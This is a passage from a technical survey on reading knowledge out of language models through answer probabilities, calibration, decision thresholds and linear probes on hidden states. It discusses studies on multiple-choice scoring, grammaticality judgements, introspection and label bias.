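Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.3 each, and another has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The short answer has the higher total log probability (−2.41 versus −3.47), but the long answer has the higher average per token (−0.69 versus −1.20). Dividing by length can also overcorrect. After "Rio de", the word "Janeiro" is almost certain, which raises the average for the whole name whether or not Rio is the right answer.

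### When synonyms share the probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how a listed answer can get a low probability because the model puts more on another wording of the same idea. For example, a test asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". The model may well favour a bath but put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not on the list.

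Suppose the model gives "Bathtub" a probability of 0.30, "A bathtub" 0.20, "A tub" 0.10, "Puddle" 0.02 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.01. The four names for a bath total 0.61, about thirty times the probability of "Puddle". But if the listed options include "Whirlpool bath" and none of the more probable names, a researcher who scores only those options will record "Puddle" as the model's answer.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by asking how much the question raises the probability of each option. They divide by the option's probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:", and choose the option with the highest ratio:

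P(y | x) / P(y | neutral prompt).

If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after the neutral prompt and "Puddle" has 0.001, the ratios are 100 and 20, so the right option scores higher. The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly two things are associated.

Their results for the largest GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, show how much accuracy depends on the formula. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

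| Test | Total probability | Length-normalised | PMI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The smallest GPT-3 in their comparison, with 2.7 billion parameters, got only 17.2% of OpenBookQA questions right when scored by total probability, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The option that was most probable without the question was correct 10% of the time, so the model's preference for common phrases biased it towards wrong answers. Scoring by the PMI ratio raised accuracy to 42.8%, which shows that the model's probabilities contained a good deal of information about the answers that total probability did not reveal.

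However, no formula is best on every test. The largest model scores 24 points lower on HellaSwag with the PMI ratio than with length normalisation. A researcher who tries all three formulas and reports the highest score has used the correct answers to choose the formula, so the score overstates what the probabilities show on their own.

Competition between synonyms also can't explain every wrong choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition cannot change the outcome if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the top two have 0.6 and 0.2 and all unlisted strings together have 0.1, the runner-up would reach only 0.3 even if it received all of that 0.1. In the bath example, unlisted strings have nearly all the probability and the gap is 0.01, so the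 listed options alone are very weak evidence of which answer is most probable once synonyms are counted.

### The dispute over grammar

The debate over asking a model versus reading its probabilities has been most active in the study of grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three models 80 sentences and asked ten times about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The sentences covered eight phenomena, including adverb order and verb agreement with a distant subject. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT, all of them post-trained.

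The models were 59%, 56% and 57% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They answered yes 75% of the time overall, and davinci3 did so 89% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models often changed their answer when asked the same question again. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack the stable command of grammar that people have.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical member of each pair a higher probability. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding,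 where one clause sits inside another, as in "the manuscript that the student who the catalogue confused was studying". People scored only 47% on those sentences.

The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept. The less probable a sentence was compared with its partner, the fewer people judged it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. When Hu and colleagues asked the models to judge grammaticality in the exact form people had seen, both still answered close to chance, even though their probabilities ranked the sentences almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are also post-trained, did better than people with that prompt, so not all language models fail this way.

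In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original researchers objected that the new test compared sentences in pairs instead of judging each one on its own. They are right about that change. A person can reject "Apple ate I an" without seeing a better version. If a model's probabilities contained the same ability, one might expect a probability threshold to separate good sentences from bad ones.

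Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that no such threshold should exist, even for a model with perfect grammar. They treat a sentence as the expression of a message m, which the writer puts into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

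where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. A common message with a grammatical error can therefore be more probable than a rare message without one. For instance, the base model GPT-2 finds "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", because people on Earth usually write about one moon.

Suppose a common message has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a rare one has 10⁻¹², and an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. The grammatical sentences then have probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹², and the ungrammatical ones 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁵. The grammatical sentence is more probable in both pairs. But when all four sentences are ranked together, the rare grammatical one falls below the common ungrammatical one, and the AUC is only 0.75.

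The measurements fit this account. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested two base models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, on five collections of English sentences. The models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. But when the sentences were mixed together, the AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability never exceeded 0.75. Correcting for length and word frequency helped only a little.

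The account also limits what a researcher can infer from a single pair. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares the method to judging whether a dish has too much salt from a diner's look of disgust, which too much oregano would also produce. Odd meanings lower a sentence's probability, as bad grammar does, so a low probability is evidence about grammar only if the two sentences match in everything else. The pairs do show that the models' probabilities respond to the grammatical contrasts. Showing whether a base model also encodes the grammaticality of a single sentence, without a comparison, requires other evidence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on base models' hidden states generally separates grammatical sentences from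 ungrammatical ones better than probability does.

### Whether a model can report its own preferences

If a model's answers about grammar are unreliable, it may be because they poorly report knowledge that its probabilities show directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 base and post-trained models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

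Most models did well by both methods but got different pairs wrong under each. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.25 between the methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two accurate methods can have a low kappa. If each were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would give the same verdict on 82% of pairs and still have a kappa of 0.

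Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. The answers matched both about equally well, so they appear to reflect what such models have in common rather than any special access to the model's own probabilities.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when asked for an answer. So a large model's answers can show knowledge of grammar that comparing the probabilities of two sentences misses.

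### Correct answers among the top tokens

Scoring candidate answers requires a list of them. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead look at the tokens the model ranks highest when it is about to answer. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens. A model that wrongly names Seattle as the capital of Washington state may still give "Olympia" a high probability.

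Tao and colleagues tested nine models on questions about general knowledge, films and books. One, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is post-trained, and the paper does not state whether the others are base or chat versions. The prompt told the model to say "unsure" if it did not know, and gave an invented country as an example of when to do so. On general-knowledge questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA3-8B answered 9.8% correctly, but its Hits@5 was 48.3%, its Hits@50 was 83.4% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model holds much more knowledge than its answers show.

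However, a correct token among the top 100 may be a guess. If a question asks for the capital of an American state, a model that knows the names of the 50 capitals but not which state each belongs to could put all of them in its top 50 tokens and score 100% at k = 50. At k = 5, choosing capitals at random would still succeed 10% of the time. A fair test needs a baseline for guessing, such as how often the top tokens contain the answer to a different question of the same type, but Tao and colleagues don't give one.

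Their matching rule makes guessing even easier, because a token counts if it shares three consecutive letters with the correct answer. The word "and" would match Finland, Poland or Iceland. Even with k at 1, the paper reports a score of 17.2% for LLaMA3-8B on general knowledge, well above the share of full answers the model got right.

Some of the results look more like loose matching than hidden knowledge. From the most popular subjects to the most obscure, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy falls by about half, from 9.8% to 5.1%, but its Hits@100 falls only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that the model remembers obscure subjects but fails to express this knowledge. But a measure that mostly counted guesses would also barely change. And on popular books, LLaMA3-8B's Hits@100 is 67.8%, while LLaMA3-70B's is 44.2%. It would be surprising if the larger model knew so much less about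 them.

Their other experiment is more informative because the model must produce a complete correct answer. They blocked "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, such as blanks, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy on popular general-knowledge questions rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so the option to say "unsure" had clearly kept it from giving many correct answers. Some other models improved much less, and Mistral-7B-Instruct gained only 0.2 points.

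For LLaMA3-8B, the gain was 3.8 points, from 9.8% to 13.6%. More than half of its original replies had been uninformative, so the model's next choice seems to have been correct for fewer than one in thirteen of those. When this model replied "unsure", it was usually right not to answer. The experiment supports Tao and colleagues' claim that prompting can suppress knowledge, but it suggests that much less knowledge is hidden than the Hits@100 figures imply.

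### Real and invented history

A model might also show knowledge by assigning lower probability to false statements than to true ones. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training, and measured its perplexity on descriptions of historical events. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

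They used 92 descriptions of each kind. Descriptions of real events had an average perplexity of 31.3. Descriptions of invented events, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire, averaged 74.7, 2.39 times as high. Descriptions that added a fictional act to a real event had the highest average, 132.8. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying.

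The text the model wrote showed no matching doubt. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard" in its continuations and found them in 8.3% of samples on familiar topics and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the phrases expressed uncertainty. Classical texts often have a minister say "this foolish minister does not know" before answering confidently, and the model had learned the formula as part of the style. The difference is weak evidence, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

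Chen and colleagues argue that the perplexity gap reflects factual knowledge and not memorised sentences, because the full descriptions of real events appeared at most once in the training text. But they also found that parts of those descriptions appeared much more often. The phrase for "the fourth year of Zhenguan", a Tang reign period, appeared 1,014 times, and the phrase in which the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi appeared 40 times. Phrases from the invented events, such as "conquer the Arab Empire" and "Zhang Qian from India", never appeared. A model that had only learned which words tend to go together would also assign higher perplexity to the invented events.

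The descriptions with fictional acts have a similar problem. Flying is an odd thing to find in an exam record, no matter who took the exam. An improbable message lowers a sentence's probability whether or not the model has any record of the facts, which is the same difficulty Hu, Wilcox and colleagues describe for grammar.

Results from other base models strengthen this worry. Across four versions of GPT-2, tested on 30 English descriptions each of invented and real events, the ratio of invented-event to real-event perplexity rose with model size from 1.70 to 2.51. Of three Japanese models, however, only the largest showed the expected pattern, with a ratio of 1.57. In the smallest, the real events had the higher perplexity, 252 against 138. That difference was not statistically significant with only 30 descriptions of each kind, but it suggests that wording alone can shift perplexity by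 a large amount.

Swapping details between real events could separate factual knowledge from familiarity with the words. For example, if general A defeated the Turks and general B defeated the Koreans, the false versions would say that A defeated the Koreans and B defeated the Turks. Together, the false versions contain the same names and phrases as the true ones. If the model assigned higher probability to the true versions, word frequency couldn't explain the difference, and the result would show that the model associates each general with the right enemy, which is at least a simple kind of factual knowledge.

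The lack of expressed doubt is also understandable, because a base model predicts how a text will continue, and an author who has just written that Zhang Qian returned from India with the art of flying is unlikely to add that nobody knows whether this happened. The model's continuation, "The Emperor was greatly pleased", is a reasonable prediction even if the model represented the claim as improbable. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training to say "I don't know". Their tests of eight models, all with fewer than 1.6 billion parameters, show that such phrases did not track ignorance in small base models given simple prompts. The tests don't show what a larger base model would write after examples of authors who admit what they don't know.

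### Whether the probabilities match how often the model is right

A model's probabilities could indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong, even if its text never expresses uncertainty. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives its preferred answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of those answers should be correct.

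Checking this is easy when the answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an influential early study, used such questions and popularised a measure called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". If the model is calibrated, about 80% of answers with a P(True) of 0.8 will be right. P(True) works for answers of any length because the judgement is always a single token. But the model must understand the question about its answer, and Song and colleagues' results on grammar are a reason not to assume that its judgement matches the probabilities it used to write the answer.

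Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration over meanings without asking the model to judge itself. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. In effect, this estimates

P(meaning | question) = Σ P(string | question),

where the sum runs over every string with that meaning. Adding up synonyms in this way removes surface-form competition. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

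Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining could produce this kind of calibration even though its objective doesn't refer to meanings. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on only 60% of them. Its average log loss, scored only on whether its preferred meaning is right, is about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should push it in that direction. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They only assume that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn.

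The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. They therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but that calibration could fail after preference training or when the model reasons step by step, because it can't predict where the reasoning will lead.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and were usually overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on worked examples were both fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with Direct Preference Optimization,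 which uses preferences between pairs of answers, was much worse. This is probably because training on worked examples uses the same log loss as pretraining, which penalises false confidence, while preference training uses a different objective.

Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 20 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 30 give different wrong answers, the measured confidence is 40% even though the most common answer is correct. A single sample would therefore understate what the full set shows.

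These results suggest that the absence of doubt in the Classical Chinese model's text doesn't mean the model was certain, since a base model's uncertainty can show in how much its answers vary, even when each one sounds confident. It also seems possible to train a model to put this uncertainty into words. As Chen and colleagues recount, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, and its statements were well calibrated. They suggested that the base model already represented its own uncertainty internally. Preference training can work against this, since a 2024 study that Chen and colleagues cite found that the preference data used to train chat models is biased against hedged answers.

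Good calibration doesn't imply much knowledge, however. A model can be perfectly calibrated on a balanced four-option test by giving every option a probability of 0.25, which requires no knowledge of the answers. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, accurate base models were no better calibrated than inaccurate ones when they answered directly. A model can also be well calibrated over a whole set of questions but poorly calibrated on common misconceptions. In the earlier example of informed and uninformed authors, the model gives the mistaken answer a probability of 0.56, which matches how often people write it. On a set of such questions, the model would give its preferred answers a probability of 0.56, and all of them would be wrong.

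## When the model ranks answers correctly but its yes-or-no threshold is off

A model can give the same answer to every question while its output probabilities still separate the right cases from the wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a post-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions were false, so its accuracy was 50%. Changing a single number raised its accuracy to 81%.

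### The logic task

The questions come from proofs that *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) generated with GPT-5 for another purpose. The set has 600 proofs, made by writing out each of 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps in 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues showed the model the premises of each proof with a candidate conclusion and asked for one word, YES or NO.

The researchers paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reversed a statement, for example by adding "not". In 46 it swapped in something else from the premises, and in 27 it exchanged two parts of the conclusion. A language model wrote these false conclusions and might have left traces in them, so the researchers made 503 more with fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those as well. Reversing the order of the two options made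 no difference.

A linear probe on the hidden states, however, separated true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30, so the probe could not succeed by learning what a true conclusion looks like in one particular proof. Its AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure. Across layers, the AUC was no higher than 0.60 in the first few and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the network computes the answer gradually instead of picking it up from individual words.

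Part of the probe's success came from conclusions that sound implausible in any context. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions. The best evidence that the model uses the premises comes from conclusions that swap the roles of the same words, as when "A pays B" becomes "B pays A". On these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model does check conclusions against premises, but less well than the figure of 0.964 suggests.

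### How a constant offset erases a good ranking

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its final hidden state h by a fixed list of weights for that token and adds up the results. The margin between YES and NO is therefore

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h,

where u is the difference between the two lists of weights. By the softmax formula, P(YES) / P(NO) = eᵐ. If the model has to choose between the two words and takes the more probable one, it answers YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below zero. The size of the margin has no effect on the answer.

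*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) splits margins of this kind into a baseline and a part specific to the prompt. If h̄ is the average final hidden state over all the questions, then

m = u · h̄ + u · (h − h̄).

The term u · h̄ is the same for every question, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUC. But if it is large enough, it makes every margin positive, and the model gives the same answer to every question.

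Suppose three true conclusions have margins of 3.9, 3.4 and 2.8, and three false ones have margins of 3.1, 2.4 and 2.0. All six are above zero, so the model answers YES six times and gets three right. Yet the true conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. If we require a margin above 2.6 for a YES, the model gets five right. It still accepts the false conclusion at 3.1, and a threshold high enough to reject that one would also reject the true conclusion at 2.8.

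These made-up margins average 2.93, which is 4.7 times their standard deviation. The real margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. All 1,200 were positive, but they still ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Psychologists study such judgements with signal-detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity as the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of case, in units of its spread, and the criterion as the position of the threshold. Qwen3-0.6B had fairly good sensitivity and an extreme criterion.

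### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. The new threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. With this threshold, an answer counts as YES only when YES has at least about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. If the margins of true and false conclusions form two equally wide bell curves, the highest possible accuracy with an AUC of 0.887 is about 80%, so the new threshold recovered practically all the accuracy the margin allowed. This is strong evidence of elicitation, because a single number cannot contain the answers to 1,200 questions.

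Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%, without using any correct answers. But this worked only because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were true. If nine in ten had been true, the median would have made the model wrongly answer NO to at least 40% of the questions. The right threshold also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers reused a threshold on a different phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

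Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting a threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 without examples and 0.893 with them). The examples reordered some questions (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79), but most of the gain in accuracy came from recentring the margins. This may help explain why few-shot prompts can work even with random labels.

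Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation that the model does not perform when it answers immediately. The probe on the original hidden states was almost as accurate, at 89.8%, but this does not show that the probe and the written reasoning use the same information.

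### Earlier work on label bias

Base models showed the same pattern years earlier. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 with few-shot prompts and found that the models favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end or common in the pretraining text. When a film-review prompt gave three positive examples followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With another prompt it called too many reviews positive, but it would have been 94% accurate if the threshold for "Positive" had been a probability of 68% instead of 50%.

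This work also shows that worked examples can create an offset as well as remove one. Reordering four examples changed the same model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Worked examples therefore recentre the margins only if their own biases cancel the model's.

To correct the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with a meaningless one such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input, so they rescaled its probabilities to make the labels equally likely. The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But on the logic task its accuracy reached only 55.9%, and the estimated offset shifted by two standard deviations depending on the meaningless text.

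*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) suggests a reason. It found that a test's subject matter can push a model towards one label, so it estimates the bias from random words taken from the test's own texts. "N/A" doesn't resemble a proof, so an estimate based on it may miss a bias that appears only when the model reads one.

Later models still have strong label biases. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether something that is probably true might be true. Most of the models, which included instruction-tuned and reasoning models, leaned towards Yes or towards No regardless of the logic. They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was Yes and those whose right answer was No, and used the lower figure as its score, so a model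 that always says Yes scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance. The direction of the bias varies between models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested leaned towards "no".

### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues add a comparison with the hidden states to this work. When a model's answers are no better than chance, they propose measuring the AUC of both the margin and a linear probe on the hidden states. If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is wrong, and adjusting it should fix the answers. If the probe does well but the margin's AUC is near 0.5, the hidden states contain the answer but the output weights use the wrong direction, so a repair needs access to the hidden states. If neither does well, the model has no knowledge that a linear probe can find, and neither repair should work.

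Comparing a probe with the model's written answers is not enough to distinguish a wrong threshold from a wrong direction. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. A probe was about 97% accurate and the models' Yes and No answers were about 50% accurate, but either fault could produce this gap.

To test the diagnoses, Villuri and colleagues used a maze task in which a false answer can't be identified from the answer alone. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model must answer whether the ant ends at a given position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

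| Task (Qwen3-0.6B, post-trained) | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, both measures are close to chance, so the model seems not to have computed the ant's position. This shows that a probe with plenty of training data does not always find an answer when a model fails.

The short-path results fit less well with the paper's main conclusion that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The margin achieves about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance on the logic task, but less than half on the short paths. Probes also beat output probabilities by 40% on average on the factual questions of Gekhman and colleagues. A wrong threshold explains the logic result well, but researchers have to measure how much it explains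 on each of the other tasks.

### When the ranking is reversed

Villuri and colleagues repeated the logic test with five post-trained models, varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since an offset that large puts nearly all the margins on one side of zero. More informatively, the margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did. For Phi-3.5-mini, for example, it stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across all 18 combinations.

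When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. A conclusion that followed scored below one that didn't 97% of the time, so any threshold that accepted most of the valid conclusions would accept even more of the invalid ones. Even after the best correction, accuracy was about 50%. The model clearly had the information, because swapping the two letters in the scoring would give an AUC of 0.97. But a researcher needs some questions with known answers to find out that the letters are reversed.

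The words a model is told to answer with can cause a similar problem. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) told instruction-tuned models to answer "No" if a proposed answer was correct and "Yes" if it was not. The models' own verdicts had an AUC of 0.617, while a probe trained under the same instruction reached 0.805.

Base models can also rank statements backwards, with an AUC below 0.5, even when the answer words have their normal meanings. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that a misplaced threshold can't explain this, because no threshold can push an AUC below 0.5. He asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model. Two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, answered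 "False" almost every time, but their answers ranked the statements with AUCs of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus. A new threshold would help OLMo 2 somewhat but not Apertus.

These two models' answers may have depended on whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on their hidden states for statements without negation, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. Training the models on example conversations raised the AUC of both models' answers to about 0.99 or higher. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B did not have this problem.

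Laubrock also found that examples in the prompt can improve the ranking as well as recentre the margins. He asked base and post-trained models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On short chat messages, 16 labelled examples improved the ranking in 8 of 11 conditions. For the base model Gemma 3 4B, the AUC rose from about 0.44 to 0.63. Laubrock argues that the examples show a model which features go with which label and do not give it a new ability. That is plausible, but a better ranking is weaker evidence of elicitation than a shifted threshold, because labelled examples of AI writing contain information about what AI writing looks like.

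### Larger models and base models

On the logic task, only the smallest models had a problem with the offset. The post-trained Qwen3-4B answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, and slightly under half of its margins were above zero. Qwen3-8B scored lower, at 84.8%, only because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When Villuri and colleagues instead classified its answers by applying a fitted threshold to the margin, its accuracy was 94.2%.

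Probes added little at these sizes. Their AUC was 0.010 higher than the margin's for the 4B model and 0.008 higher for the 8B model. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe got 63% of those right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

The researchers also tested two base models. The 0.6B base model already had the offset. Its margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero and it answered YES almost every time, even though the margins ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.91. The 4B base model had an offset of only −0.2 and was 91.4% accurate. Post-training therefore did not create the offset in the small model. It is unclear whether post-training made the offset worse, because the base and post-trained models received prompts in different formats, and the post-trained 0.6B model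 ranked the conclusions much worse when given the base model's prompt.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset comes from pretraining in small models and disappears with scale. Two base models from one family are weak evidence for this, and in Laubrock's tests, OLMo 2 and Apertus, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, still answered "False" to nearly every negated statement. The logic and maze tasks are also synthetic and in English, and none of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to ordinary questions or much larger models. The researchers also did not test whether shifting the offset in the hidden states would change the answers.

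### Why the answers had to be one word

Villuri and colleagues began with a more common kind of experiment, in which models write out the conclusion themselves and a probe predicts whether it is correct. A classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as or better than the probes, which had seemed to work. For the 4B model, with two language models judging correctness strictly, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognise without looking at hidden states.

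*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly reports that, for detecting false statements in a model's writing, response length alone often works as well as more complex detectors.

The way answers are graded can also mislead researchers. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, 15.7% of answers passed, compared with 5.5% under the strict judges. Keyword overlap depends partly on length and format, so a probe that detected only those features would still appear to detect correctness, even on new kinds of proof. The hidden states may well contain knowledge of whether a written answer is right, but a probe is evidence of this only if it outperforms a classifier given the text alone.

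## Knowledge found in the hidden states but not in the output

A misplaced threshold makes a model's answers less accurate than its output probabilities would allow, and researchers can correct it without looking inside the network. A stronger claim is that the hidden states contain knowledge that the output probabilities don't reflect. Gekhman and colleagues tested this for facts by comparing a trained probe with three ways of scoring answers from a model's probabilities.

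### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

A model may answer the same question differently depending on the wording and the decoding method, so Gekhman and colleagues do not judge it by any single answer. They take the plausible answers to a question and pair each correct one with each wrong one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which a scoring method S ranks the correct answer higher:

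K(q, S) = (pairs where S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (all pairs).

K works like an AUC calculated separately for each question. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording to save computation.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, while internal ones can also use its hidden states. A model has "hidden knowledge" of a set of facts if some internal method gets a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

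The three external methods were the probability of the answer given the question, the same probability normalised for length, and P(True), which comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and answer.

For each model, the test set had about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, all post-trained. Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1. A different language model judged which answers were correct. In a manual check, 91% to 100% of the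 answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation. In 64% of questions the samples did not include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2 was the incorrect one. If they had included many questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer at all, which would not help it rank two answers to the same question.

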